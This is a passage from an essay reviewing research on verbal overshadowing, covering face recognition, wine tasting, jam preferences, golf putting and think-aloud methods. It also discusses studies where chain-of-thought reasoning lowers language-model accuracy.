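The original explanation for verbal overshadowing was that people who have described a face later rely on their description instead of their memory of the face. For example, a witness might write that the robber had a square jaw and short brown hair. If she then compares photographs with those words, she will do badly whenever several of the men fit them. This explanation predicts that the effect will be strongest in people who write poor descriptions, and that describing one face will not interfere with recognizing another.

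Neither prediction has held up consistently. In *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift* (2002), Schooler counted some studies in which worse descriptions went with worse recognition, and more in which they did not. Dehon and colleagues later found no connection either. Dodson, Johnson and Schooler had people describe one of two faces they had seen, and recognition of both suffered. Brown and Lloyd-Jones showed people twelve faces and had them describe only the last one, which impaired recognition of the others too. Reliance on a faulty description is hard to square with these last two results, because a witness would have no obvious reason to use a description of one man to look for another.

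These results led Schooler to favor the second explanation. People normally recognize a face by the arrangement of its parts, which is hard to put into words. To describe the face, they have to consider the nose, the eyes and the chin one at a time, and they may still be doing this when they see the lineup. Polanyi's batsman has a similar problem when he looks at his bat. This explanation predicts that describing one face will also impair recognition of other faces, that the impairment can occur without any use of words, and that a suitable nonverbal activity will undo it.

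Macrae and Lewis tested the second of these predictions. They showed people the robbery video and then, without having anyone describe the robber, showed them large letters made up of many small ones. People who had to attend to the small letters were worse at recognizing the robber than a control group, and people who attended to the large letters were better. Finger tested the third prediction by having people describe the robber and then listen to music or complete a maze before the recognition test. After either activity, describing him no longer impaired recognition.

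Whether describing a face impairs recognition also seems to depend on the kind of face and the kind of description. Fallshore and Schooler (1995), in *Verbal vulnerability of perceptual expertise*, found that describing White faces impaired White participants' recognition of them, while describing African American faces did not. They attributed this difference to expertise, since people have the most practice with faces of their own race and may rely more on the whole face when recognizing them. In another study, describing the personality that a face suggested did not impair recognition, perhaps because it didn't require anyone to consider the features separately.

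This varied evidence counts against the idea that a verbal description simply replaces the visual memory. But much of it comes from single experiments done when results on verbal overshadowing were least consistent. The 2014 replication repeated only the basic procedure, so it does not directly support the studies with letters, music or undescribed faces.

*Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* presents a better version of the first explanation, using a simulated network in which describing a face alters the stored memory of it. The damage depended on how well the description fitted the wrong faces as well as the right one. An accurate description could therefore still do harm if it also fitted the other men in the lineup, and researchers who checked only its accuracy would find no connection with recognition. Altering one memory in the simulation also disturbed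 others, so the harm to undescribed faces does not rule this explanation out.

Wilson and colleagues found evidence that the content of a description matters. Descriptions written right after the video contained more words that would help distinguish the robber from the other men in the photographs than delayed descriptions did. The researchers then gave 128 students who had not seen the video one description each and asked them to pick out the robber from eight men. Of the students given an immediate description, 14% succeeded, compared with 3% of those given a delayed one. A witness's own delayed description would therefore be a poor guide for her. But random picking would succeed about 13% of the time, so even the immediate descriptions were of little use to a stranger. The difference between the groups was also only about nine successes against two.

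The two explanations also differ on when describing a face should do the most harm. If people recognize the face less well because they are still examining features one at a time, the harm should be greatest when the lineup soon follows the description. If the cause is their reliance on a vague description, the harm should come from waiting too long to write it. In 1999, Finger and Pezdek put a delay between the description and the test and found that the harm decreased, which favors the first prediction. The difference in the quality of descriptions favors the second. Both explanations could be true, in which case the timing that produced the 16-point loss in 2014 would have combined a late description with a lineup soon after it.

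### Six tasks for language models

The words in a language model's chain of thought can influence its answer, as a witness's description may influence her choice. Reasoning in words usually helps models, especially in mathematics and logic. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used psychology to look for cases where it does harm. They chose six tasks from experiments in which verbal thinking had made people do worse, enlarged each one, and tested models of the time with and without an instruction to reason first.

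They did not expect the harm to carry over to all six tasks. Three involve patterns or images that are hard to put into words, and a model that reasons in words might have the same trouble with them as people do. On the other three, people seemed to fail because they lacked training in logic, had trouble holding many facts in memory, or stopped using a physical intuition that models probably don't have. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, one of three models that did all six tasks both ways.

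| Task | GPT-4o answering directly | GPT-4o with a chain of thought | Other models with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% | Six lost 2 to 9 points, and one showed no significant change |
| Matching faces | 64.0% | 51.2% | All five lost 2 to 14 points |
| Categories with exceptions | 2.9 rounds to learn | 12.5 rounds to learn | Two needed more than twice as many rounds |
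| Contradictory statements | 53.2% | 93.9% | Two gained and two lost |
| Tilted cups | 38% | 40% | No significant change |
| Choosing an apartment | 80% | 87% | Two gained 12 to 14 points, and one lost 23 |

An artificial grammar is a set of rules for producing strings of letters. People who study examples can often tell which new strings follow the rules without being able to state the rules, and in some experiments they do worse when they have to put their reasons into words. Liu and colleagues gave the models 15 strings from a grammar and asked whether a new string belonged with them. They used 4,400 problems from 100 grammars. Half of the new strings had one wrong letter, so guessing would score 50%.

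The most quoted result from this test, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview always reasoned before answering, so the researchers could not test it without reasoning. Instead, they compared its score of 57.7% on 440 problems with the 94.0% that GPT-4o scored on them by answering directly. The models may have differed in other ways, so GPT-4o's own loss of 23.1 points when it reasoned first is better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, did slightly better with reasoning than without.

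The face task adapted the 1990 experiment. Each model saw a computer-generated face and then had to pick the same person from five pictures. All five matched in race, gender, age group, eye color, and hair length, color and type, so a list of those features would not identify the right one. All six models did worse after reasoning, though the drop for one was not statistically significant. Two scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.8% to 94.8%.

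This only partly resembles the 1990 experiment. Human witnesses had to remember the robber, while the models received the first face together with the others, so their descriptions cannot have replaced a fading memory. The models may have given the words too much weight compared with the pictures, which would be closer to the explanation based on features.

In the third task, the model sorted ten vehicles into two categories and learned after each guess whether it was right. It repeated the list until it made no mistakes or had completed 15 rounds. One feature predicted the category correctly for 80% of the vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique license plate, so the model could instead remember the right answer for each one. People who try to explain the categories tend to look for a general rule and get stuck on the exceptions. GPT-4o did much the same when it reasoned first. After 15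 rounds, it sorted only about eight of the ten correctly, which is how many the rule would get right. When it answered directly, it usually sorted all ten correctly by the second or third round.

The researchers also showed that the harm was avoidable for this task. When they firmly told the model to match license plates, it did as well with a chain of thought as without one. The model's usual reasoning had followed the wrong strategy.

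The next three tasks turned out differently. In one, people read a pair of contradictory statements, such as "if A then always B" and "A, but not B." Those who first explained how both could be true became worse at noticing the contradiction. Models had seen a great deal of formal logic in training, and with reasoning, GPT-4o improved from near chance to 93.9% on the largest set of statements. But some models got worse, as people had. On the same set, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had done best without reasoning, lost 5 points, and Claude 3 Opus lost about 4.

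In the cup task, participants judge how much water to put in an empty cup so that, when it and a second cup are tilted by the same angle, the water reaches both rims at the same time. People do better if they imagine tilting the cups than if they think it through in words. The models, which had to choose one of four marks on a picture, scored between 31% and 42% whether or not they reasoned first, and none of the differences was significant. With only 100 problems, though, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

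In the apartment experiment, people read 48 statements about four apartments, for four seconds per statement. Those who then did a distracting task chose better than those who deliberated. Liu and colleagues gave the models far more statements, but the models could refer back to them while reasoning and in effect add up the good and bad points. The row in the table covers the sets in which one apartment was clearly best. When the difference was smallest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still improved from 50% to 62%, while GPT-4o fell from 47% to 45%. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse because it often failed to give any answer after deliberating.

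To test whether psychology had helped them find cases where a chain of thought does harm, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without one. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier set, and none showed as large an average loss. This is good evidence that their tasks were unusual, but weaker evidence that human failures predict model failures in general, because the 50 results came from only six tasks and results from the same task are not independent. Half of the tasks showed no consistent harm, which the researchers said might be due to changes they had made to the human experiments. They did not claim that people and models fail for the same reasons.

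### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues tested models that are now old. Developers have since trained models specifically to produce long chains of thought, so the older models' scores are not a reliable guide to what current models do. Newer evidence, mostly from other tasks, also shows that more written reasoning can lower accuracy on some questions while raising it on others.

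In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, longer reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker means in a social situation, where the literal reading is often wrong. It sometimes hurt on questions about everyday physics and on trick questions about the scope of a word, by changing direct answers that had been right.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a more general pattern that researchers call overthinking, in which a model's accuracy often rises and then falls as it reasons for longer. Question difficulty may explain part of this pattern, since models tend to write more when a question is hard. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong answers used over three times as many tokens (the units of text a model produces) as right ones, but that alone does not show that the extra text caused the errors.

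*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides more convincing evidence because it included an intervention. It tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or intend, and long reasoning was again associated with failure. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that the length itself caused some of the failures. The models also tended to work backward from the multiple-choice options and justify one of them. Having them reason to a conclusion before matching it to an option helped.

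Overthinking may have a different cause from verbal overshadowing. A longer chain of reasoning has more steps that can go wrong, on any subject. If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no error. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes this kind of explanation and proposes another, based on limits in how much earlier text a model can attend to. Both explanations predict that long chains do the most harm. If the problem is instead that words suit the task badly, even a short chain should hurt performance, and reasoning in another form should help. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites models that reason with images or internal activations instead of words, and that do better than verbal chains of thought on several tasks.

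Reasoning can also make a model act worse as an agent. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compared how a model directed searches and other tools with and without explicit reasoning. In some cases where reasoning hurt, the model did a calculation in text and got it wrong, whereas without reasoning it would have run a program. In others, it concluded that a document was unavailable and never searched for it. People make a similar mistake when they talk themselves out of looking something up, but this has little to do with faces or colors.

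The closest follow-up to the artificial grammar work is *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which starts from the idea that tests of implicit bias, like artificial grammars, measure associations a model has absorbed from the statistics of its examples. If written reasoning weakens the influence of these associations, it should reduce both accuracy on the grammars, where the associations are correct, and bias on the social tests, where they are unwanted. The study found less bias with reasoning switched on, but only on some of the tests.

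## Putting wine, jam and golf into words

Most people recognize faces easily but describe them badly. Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, proposed that describing a face hurts memory for it because of this gap. In their view, putting an experience into words hurts memory for it when a person's perceptual skill is more developed than their vocabulary.

They reasoned that someone who has just described a taste relies more on her words and less on her memory of the taste. This does little harm to a beginner, whose memory of the taste was poor anyway, or to a trained taster, whose words are nearly as good as her memory. The person at risk is someone who can tell red wines apart after years of drinking them, but can only describe one as "fruity and quite strong," which would fit many others. They could not test the whole idea with faces, because almost nobody has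 a trained vocabulary for describing faces.

### Wine drinkers with and without a vocabulary

Melcher and Schooler recruited 107 adults and grouped them by how often they drank red wine and how much formal training they had. Each person tasted a red wine from an opaque, covered cup for up to a minute. About half then spent four minutes describing it so that someone else could pick it out, while the others did a crossword. Everyone then tasted four wines, including the original, and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the one they had tasted before. A person's score was her rating for the right wine minus her average rating for the other three, so 6 was perfect and 0 meant she could not tell them apart.

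| | Novices | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 39 | 43 | 25 |
| How often they drank red wine | Less than once a month | 7 times a month on average | 10 times a month on average |
| Average score on a four-point wine quiz | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Recognition after describing the wine | Somewhat better, but not significantly | Significantly worse | Almost the same |

Among people who did the crossword, the intermediates recognized the wine about as well as the experts. But their quiz scores were closer to the novices', and they used fewer than half as many technical terms as the experts. Melcher and Schooler expected this combination of a good palate and a weak vocabulary to cause trouble.

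The descriptions suggest why novices might have gained. To fill four minutes, they often repeated one or two obvious features, usually bitterness, which one novice compared to castor oil. If the right wine was the most bitter of the four, repeating this would have helped them recognize it. Experts wrote less and described where in the mouth and in what order they noticed each taste.

Melcher and Schooler also examined whether describing the wine changed what people relied on to recognize it. Among those who did the crossword, recognition scores rose with how often a person drank red wine. Among those who described the wine, they rose with the person's quiz score instead. The theory predicts this pattern, but the difference between the groups is not clear-cut. After adjusting for how often people drank wine, the correlation between quiz score and recognition was .30 for the describers and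 .17 for the others. With only about 50 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

The harm also disappeared when everyone repeated the procedure with a second set of wines. It had faded in the same way in earlier experiments on faces and music. Melcher and Schooler suggested that people who noticed they had done badly changed their approach. Chance is a simpler explanation. Only the intermediates who described the wine and the novices who did the crossword improved significantly on the second test, and these were the groups that had done especially badly on the first. If their low scores were partly bad luck, they would have improved anyway.

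The evidence that training protects experts is weaker still, since only about a dozen experts described the wine. If describing it hurt experts as much as it seemed to hurt the intermediates, an experiment with 25 experts would miss the harm more than half the time. People also chose whether to study wine, so the experts may have differed from the intermediates in other ways. Melcher and Schooler dealt with this second problem in a 2004 experiment by training some people to recognize types of mushrooms by eye and teaching others about them conceptually. Describing a mushroom impaired recognition only for people with the visual training.

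A wine expert's memory may depend less on her vocabulary than one might expect. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* reports a test of 24 experts and 24 novices, half of whom had to name each smell as they memorized it. The experts described smells more accurately than the novices and remembered wines better, but not other smells. However, the experts who were best at naming smells were no better at remembering them. Vocabulary may still protect a taster when she has to describe a wine, but this result makes it harder to believe that her words can substitute for her memory.

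Melcher and Schooler pointed to other skills that get worse for a while as knowledge grows. In a study from the 1970s, children tried to balance blocks, some with weights hidden in one end. The youngest children found the balancing point by feel. Somewhat older children had come to believe that things balance in the middle, so they kept putting the weighted blocks there and failing. Most of those who failed succeeded once they closed their eyes. The oldest children soon adjusted their theory to fit the blocks. Radiologists also tend to become less accurate partway through training, perhaps because the reasoning they are learning competes with what they can already see. Nobody asked the children to describe anything, so words may be only one way a half-formed theory can override a good perceptual skill.

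### Reasons for liking a jam

Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued that people explain their preferences with whatever causes seem plausible. If so, asking people for their reasons might change what they prefer, as talking about carving changed the antiques dealer's prices. Wilson and Schooler (1991) tested this in *Thinking too much* with 49 students and five strawberry jams.

Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe the procedure in detail in *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*. The magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 45 jams in 1985, using seven trained tasters who scored each on 16 characteristics such as sweetness and aroma. Wilson and Schooler bought the jams ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. The students tasted all five from plastic spoons. One group then listed reasons for liking or disliking each jam, supposedly just to organize their thoughts, and threw the list away.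 The other group listed reasons for choosing their university major. A second experimenter, who did not know which list a student had written, then asked the student to rate each jam from 1 to 9 and put the ratings anonymously in a box.

Ratings from students who had written about their major had an average correlation of .55 with the experts' ranking. For students who had analyzed their reasons for liking the jams, the correlation was .11, which was not significantly different from zero.

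Wilson and Schooler suggested that analyzing reasons draws people's attention to features that are easy to mention, which they then weigh too heavily. A student might mark a jam down for being chunky because that is easier to write about than what makes it taste good. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses, and those who analyzed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion. So did students who had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler thought this exercise did harm differently, by making the courses seem more alike.

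Wilson and Schooler assigned students to the two tasks at random, so the jam experiment is good evidence that analyzing reasons changed the ratings. It is much less clear that analysis made the ratings worse. The wine experiment had a right answer, since only one of the four cups held the original wine, but there is no right jam to like. A student who enjoys very sweet jam has made no mistake if she prefers the 32nd-ranked jam to the 1st, even though seven trained tasters disagree. The tasters' ranking also depended on which 16 characteristics the magazine asked them to score, and a different list could have produced a different order. The tasters had judged the jams feature by feature too, so analysis does not by itself lead people away from the experts' ranking.

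The experts' ranking has some merit as a standard. Students who had not analyzed the jams agreed with it fairly well, so untrained people and experts probably respond to some of the same qualities. But it would be more useful to know whether people enjoy what they choose. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded that attitudes formed by thinking about reasons might be better informed and less impulsive. They let people choose a poster to take home, and those who had first thought about their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. This comes closer to showing harm, because it measures people's choices against their own later opinions.

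The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, raises two further problems with the jam experiment. Students' ratings closely matched the opinions in their written reasons, but they may have wanted to appear consistent, even though they had thrown the reasons away. Most students also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they had to explain their reactions from memory, with the tastes running together. In an early version, students who gave their reasons after each jam produced ratings that agreed better with the experts', but there were only five of these students, so the result is only suggestive.

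Wilson and Schooler drew a modest conclusion, that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making." The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues went much further, proposing that people make complex decisions better if they stop thinking about them and leave them to unconscious thought. In one of their experiments, 60% of people who solved anagrams before choosing among four imaginary cars picked the best one, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. Many laboratories could not repeat this kind of result. According to the MIT Press Reader extract, a later experiment with almost 400 people found that about 60% chose the best option however they spent the time, and a meta-analysis found that the supporting evidence came from relatively small studies. These failures count against the popular lesson that thinking less leads to better choices, but not directly against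 the jam result, because students who wrote about their major had not been told to leave the decision to their unconscious.

### Golfers who describe a putt

Success is easier to measure in putting than in judging jam, and most golfers would struggle to describe the movement. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, Flegal and Anderson (2008) tested 80 golfers and split them into a more skilled and a less skilled half by their self-reported scores. Neither half was expert. The more skilled golfers averaged about 43 strokes over nine holes, and the others about 55.

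Each golfer practiced a putt until three in a row were on target. Half of each skill group then spent five minutes writing down every detail they could remember about how they had done it. The others spent the five minutes rating the pleasantness of words unrelated to golf. Everyone then putted again until they had three in a row.

The more skilled golfers who had described their putting needed twice as many putts as the more skilled golfers who had rated words, and did no better than the less skilled golfers. Among the less skilled, describing the putt made no measurable difference, but may have helped slightly. The amount and type of detail people wrote did not seem to explain why describing the putt hurt only the more skilled golfers.

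Needing twice as many putts does not mean that a golfer has become half as accurate. If she makes each putt with probability p, the average number she needs to get three in a row is:

(1 + p + p²) / p³

A golfer who makes 70% of her putts needs about 6.4 putts to finish on average, and one who makes 52% needs about 12.7, so a fall of 18 percentage points would double the count. Luck also affects this measure a great deal. A golfer who makes exactly half of her putts needs 14 on average, but about a fifth of the time she finishes in three or four, and about a tenth of the time she needs more than 30. With only 20 golfers in each group, the real effect could be much smaller or larger than a doubling.

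In *Local Navon letter processing affects skilled behavior*, Lewis and Dawkins (2015) first tried to repeat the result with 20 regular golfers and found no significant harm from describing a putt. They noticed that some golfers had written for only a minute and then sat quietly for the other four. In a second experiment, with 16 golfers and 16 people who had never played, they kept everyone talking for the full five minutes. They also changed the task, measuring how close five balls stopped to a cross 1.5 meters away. This time, the golfers did worse after describing a putt than after reading a newspaper, while the non-golfers' accuracy barely changed.

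In the second experiment, the golfers also putted worse after describing a stranger's face. A mismatch between their putting skill and their golf vocabulary does not easily explain this, since they had not talked about golf. They also putted worse after reading out the small letters than after reading out the large ones, in the same letter task that had affected recognition of the bank robber and, in an earlier experiment, of wines. Lewis and Dawkins concluded that any analytic task might put people into a frame of mind poorly suited to a practiced skill.

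But 16 golfers is a small group, and the overall difference between golfers and non-golfers in their response to the tasks only just reached statistical significance. The researchers had also changed the instructions and the measure after the first attempt failed. Their reasons were sensible, but the finding would be much more convincing if an exact repeat of the second experiment gave the same result.

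Rhoads (2019), in *Distinguishing the effects of verbalizing a skill on performance and learning*, found that describing a skill had no detectable effect on beginners or skilled people, whether they performed again immediately or after a delay. Rhoads suggests that these people may not have known enough rules they could state for a description to interfere with. The idea comes from a 2013 experiment in which 80 beginners learned to putt. Half practiced close to the hole and made few mistakes. The others practiced from farther away, made many mistakes and reported trying more strategies. When participants later described the task, the second group's putting got worse, although that group relied more on rules they could state. The harm to the first group was too small to distinguish from chance.

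This is roughly the reverse of what the mismatch idea predicts, which is that describing a skill should do the most harm to people who learned it without many rules. But a direct comparison between the two groups was not significant, so the reversal may not be real. If both explanations are accepted, describing a skill can do harm whether or not people rely on rules, and it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

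### Attention to practiced movements

Flegal and Anderson's golfers described their putting before they took the final putts, so they were free to concentrate when they putted. Earlier researchers had studied what happens when people attend to a movement while making it.

Their work draws on a common account of how people learn skills, which the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1982. A beginner starts with rules she can state, such as keeping her wrists firm and swinging the putter straight back. She has to hold these rules in mind and apply them one at a time, which takes most of her attention. As she practices, each step begins to trigger the next without her recalling the rule, and eventually the whole stroke runs as a single routine. She can then think about something else while putting, but she remembers less about each step afterward, which makes the skill harder to describe.

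On this account, attending to a step can undo some of what practice has achieved. If the golfer checks her wrists mid-stroke, she has to pick out one part of a movement she normally makes as a whole. She may delay the next step or correct something that was already right. Attention should help a beginner, who needs the rules and has no such routine to interrupt.

Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and colleagues tested this in 2002. Experienced golfers putted more accurately while doing a second, unrelated task than while attending to their swing. The researchers then asked right-footed soccer players to dribble a ball around a line of cones. Experienced players did better with the right foot when they were distracted, but better with the left when they attended to their movements. Beginners did better with either foot when they attended. The comparison between feet is particularly useful because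 an experienced player has the same personality and knowledge of soccer with either foot, but far more practice with one of them.

Rich Masters had applied a similar idea to pressure in 1992. He taught some beginners explicit rules for putting, and had others learn while calling out random letters, which left them little attention for working out rules. When he later put both groups under stress, only the second kept improving. Masters suggested that anxious people return to the rules they learned and break the movement back into its parts. But the second group no longer had to call out letters during the stressful session, which may explain some of their improvement.

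This research helps explain the description experiments but doesn't settle how a description can do harm after it is finished. Flegal and Anderson considered two main possibilities. A golfer who has just written about her wrists may keep attending to them, in which case the description only causes the kind of distraction that Beilock and colleagues studied. Or the brain systems that handle facts may compete with those that handle practiced routines, so five minutes of intense recall temporarily suppresses the routines. Flegal and Anderson pointed out that the second explanation predicts harm to skills the person has not described. Lewis and Dawkins's result with faces favors it, because describing a stranger's face gives a golfer no particular reason to think about her wrists.

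### Experts who think about technique

Elite golfers think about their technique and sometimes have to change it. In *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, Toner and Moran asked expert golfers to make technical adjustments to their stroke while putting. These conscious adjustments changed the timing of the stroke, but the golfers holed as many putts as before.

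What a person attends to probably matters as well. In a dissertation on golf putting, Benoit criticized some studies for telling people to watch parts of the body irrelevant to the task. If golfers putt worse when told to focus on an irrelevant cue, that shows only that bad advice is distracting, and a coach would choose the cue more carefully.

Studies of golfers thinking aloud as they play also suggest that skilled putting involves a good deal of deliberate planning. *Expertise in green reading* compared 12 professionals with 12 amateurs as they approached and played a series of putts. The professionals putted better at every distance. Once on the green, they talked more about planning the outcome of the putt, while the amateurs talked more about how to carry out the stroke. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, more and less skilled golfers mentioned the mechanics of the stroke about equally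 often, and both groups voiced more thoughts on harder putts. This is evidence against the idea that skilled golfers putt automatically. Neither study shows whether talking about mechanics causes poor putting, since the golfers were free to say whatever came to mind, and a struggling player has more reason to think about her stroke.

Describing a putt should hurt professionals more than good amateurs if the professionals' strokes are even more automatic. But if years of lessons and analysis have made professionals better at describing what they do, they may lose nothing, like the trained wine tasters. In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, Michael Anderson said that professionals who have often practiced talking about their skill "might be less susceptible to it harming performance." Lewis and Dawkins left the question open because they, like Flegal and Anderson,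 had tested only amateurs. Researchers could test this by comparing professionals who play equally well but differ in how much they teach.

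## Experts thinking aloud and teaching

Flegal and Anderson's golfers spent five minutes writing down everything they could remember about a putt. People seldom talk that way while doing a task. Someone adding up a bill may just mutter the running total. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that psychologists had failed to distinguish these kinds of report and had distrusted them all. They thought that what people say they are thinking while they work is as sound as the button presses and response times that psychologists routinely accept as data. They thought Nisbett and Wilson's participants had given wrong reasons because the researchers asked for information the participants had never attended to or no longer remembered.

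### One multiplication, three kinds of report

Ericsson and Simon relied on a simple model of memory. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at once. She can report those items, and sometimes what she retrieves from long-term memory, but everything else she says about her thinking is inference.

Suppose someone has to multiply 24 by 36 in her head. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) give typical remarks from a person thinking aloud on this problem: "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see," "seven twenty." She has started with 6 × 4 = 24, carried the 2, and added it to 6 × 2 to make 14, so 6 × 24 is 144. She has then worked out that 30 × 24 is 720, and only has to add the two results to get 864.

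Other kinds of report are possible on the same problem. The examples in the last two rows of the table are invented.

| What she does | Example | Predicted effect on her thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Says words or numbers that are already in her mind | "One forty four" | None |
| Puts an image into words | "I can see the 720 lined up under the 144" | Slower, but with the same steps |
| Explains herself, or reports something she would not otherwise have attended to | "I'm starting with the 6 because that's how I learned it" | The steps may change |

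Ericsson and Simon called these Levels 1, 2 and 3, and thinking aloud covers only the first two. They recommended a multiplication like this one as a warm-up because many people, especially students, assume the researcher wants an explanation.

Explaining a calculation can change its steps because explaining requires thoughts that the calculation does not. If someone multiplying 24 by 36 has to justify her method, she may look for one that is easier to defend. She might notice that both numbers are 6 away from 30, so the answer is 30² − 6², or 900 − 36. She would reach 864 with less effort, but a researcher studying how people ordinarily multiply would have observed a different method.

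The model also predicts gaps in what she can report. She cannot say how she knows that 6 × 4 is 24, because she retrieves the answer from long-term memory without any steps she could notice. Practice widens these gaps, as it does for a golfer whose stroke has become routine. Ericsson and Simon compared the change to translating a computer program in advance into instructions the machine can run directly, which makes the program much faster but hides its intermediate results.

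Researchers can check reports given during a task against what people do next. Verplanck and Oskamp had people state a rule before placing each illustrated card in one of two piles. When the experimenters rewarded correct placement, people placed 72% of the cards correctly but stated a suitable rule only 48% of the time. Dulany and O'Connell pointed out in 1963 that guessing would explain this gap, which had seemed to show that people knew more than they could say. A person who knows the right pile for 44% of the cards and guesses on the rest will get half of those right too, which makes 72% altogether. Dulany and O'Connell also examined the rules stated on each trial and found that people had put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

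This is strong evidence that people followed the rules they stated. But stating a rule may commit people to it, so they might have sorted the cards differently if nobody had asked them to speak. To find out, researchers need to compare them with people who sort the cards in silence.

### Thinking aloud and accuracy

Ericsson and Simon described several such comparisons. In one from 1973, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or color, determined the right answer, and 20 people did the same problems silently. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the people who talked took about 50% longer.

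Asking for reasons had a larger effect. Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Those who had to give a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and did much better on a harder one afterward. A follow-up experiment found a similar benefit when people stated their reasons only to themselves, so the benefit came from finding the reasons rather than saying them aloud.

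In a 2011 meta-analysis, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 comparisons of this kind, with nearly 3,500 participants. The average effect of plain thinking aloud on accuracy, expressed as a correlation, was −.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. If people get about half of the answers right, that corresponds to a loss of about 3 percentage points, so thinking aloud may reduce accuracy slightly, but rarely by enough to matter in practice. Asking people to describe or explain their thinking improved performance on average. Both kinds of report tended to slow people down.

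*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review of how measuring people's thinking can alter it, accepts the result of the meta-analysis but says the effect may still depend on the task.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found that thinking aloud reduced accuracy on one task and improved it on another. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem to solve, some silently and others while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and raised it by 20 points when they chose the better of two gambles. It made no significant difference to accuracy on anagrams, on puzzles about visual patterns, or on average across all four tasks.

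Ericsson and Simon's theory explains only some of this. They had warned that talking might interfere with a task that fills short-term memory, as the addition did. It also seemed that talking might hurt performance on the visual puzzles, since people had to turn pictures into words, but it did no measurable harm. Talking should not have affected choices between gambles, because the gambles consisted of numbers that are easy to say. In one pair, students chose between a 32% chance of $6.90, worth $2.21 on average, and a 54% chance of $4.30, worth $2.32. The better gamble is hard to identify without multiplying, and students who had to talk may have been less willing to guess.

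Each of these accuracy figures came from only six students, who solved 45 problems apiece, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should test whether thinking aloud changes performance on their own task instead of relying on a theory to predict this. This is good advice, especially since the test needs only a group that works in silence.

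Researchers also avoid circular reasoning if they classify what people said as thinking aloud or as explaining before they check whether performance changed. When the education researcher Peter Smagorinsky argued that speaking one's thoughts transforms them, Ericsson and Simon replied that the people in his examples had been describing and explaining, not thinking aloud. They may have been right. But if a researcher decides that people must have been explaining because their performance changed, no result could count against the theory.

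### Thinking aloud and verbal overshadowing

The witnesses who described a bank robber and then failed to recognize him were not thinking aloud in this sense. Ericsson (2002), in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, pointed out that experimenters studying verbal overshadowing tell people to describe each facial feature in as much detail as possible and to keep going for the full five minutes. A witness would be unlikely to do this without being told to. Ericsson therefore attributed the poorer recognition to the prescribed description, not to putting thoughts into words as such.

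This means the two bodies of research don't directly contradict each other. But it explains only why describing a face might change performance, not why it should make performance worse. Explaining usually helped in the studies that Fox and colleagues combined, and Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people who had to describe pictures of scenes recognized them much better later. Predicting harm requires another idea, such as Melcher and Schooler's proposal that describing can hurt people's performance when their perceptual skill exceeds their vocabulary.

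The timing also differed. Fox and colleagues looked at people who talked during a task, whereas the witnesses finished their descriptions before they saw the lineup. A finding that people solve problems just as well while talking is not evidence that a description will do no harm ten minutes later.

Plain thinking aloud may also worsen performance on insight problems, which people often solve by suddenly seeing them in a new way. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported in 1993 that people solved fewer of these problems when they thought aloud. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*, a 2024 review, suggests that talking keeps attention on features that are obvious and easy to mention but irrelevant to the solution. It adds that other studies have not always found this effect.

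If the harm is real, it weakens one of Ericsson and Simon's arguments. They cited a 1937 study in which people thought aloud while solving block puzzles. Some reported a sudden insight, but the transcripts always showed the idea developing gradually. Ericsson and Simon took this as evidence that insight involves no special hidden process. But if talking makes sudden solutions less common, think-aloud transcripts will contain fewer of them than occur when people work silently.

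### What experts leave unsaid

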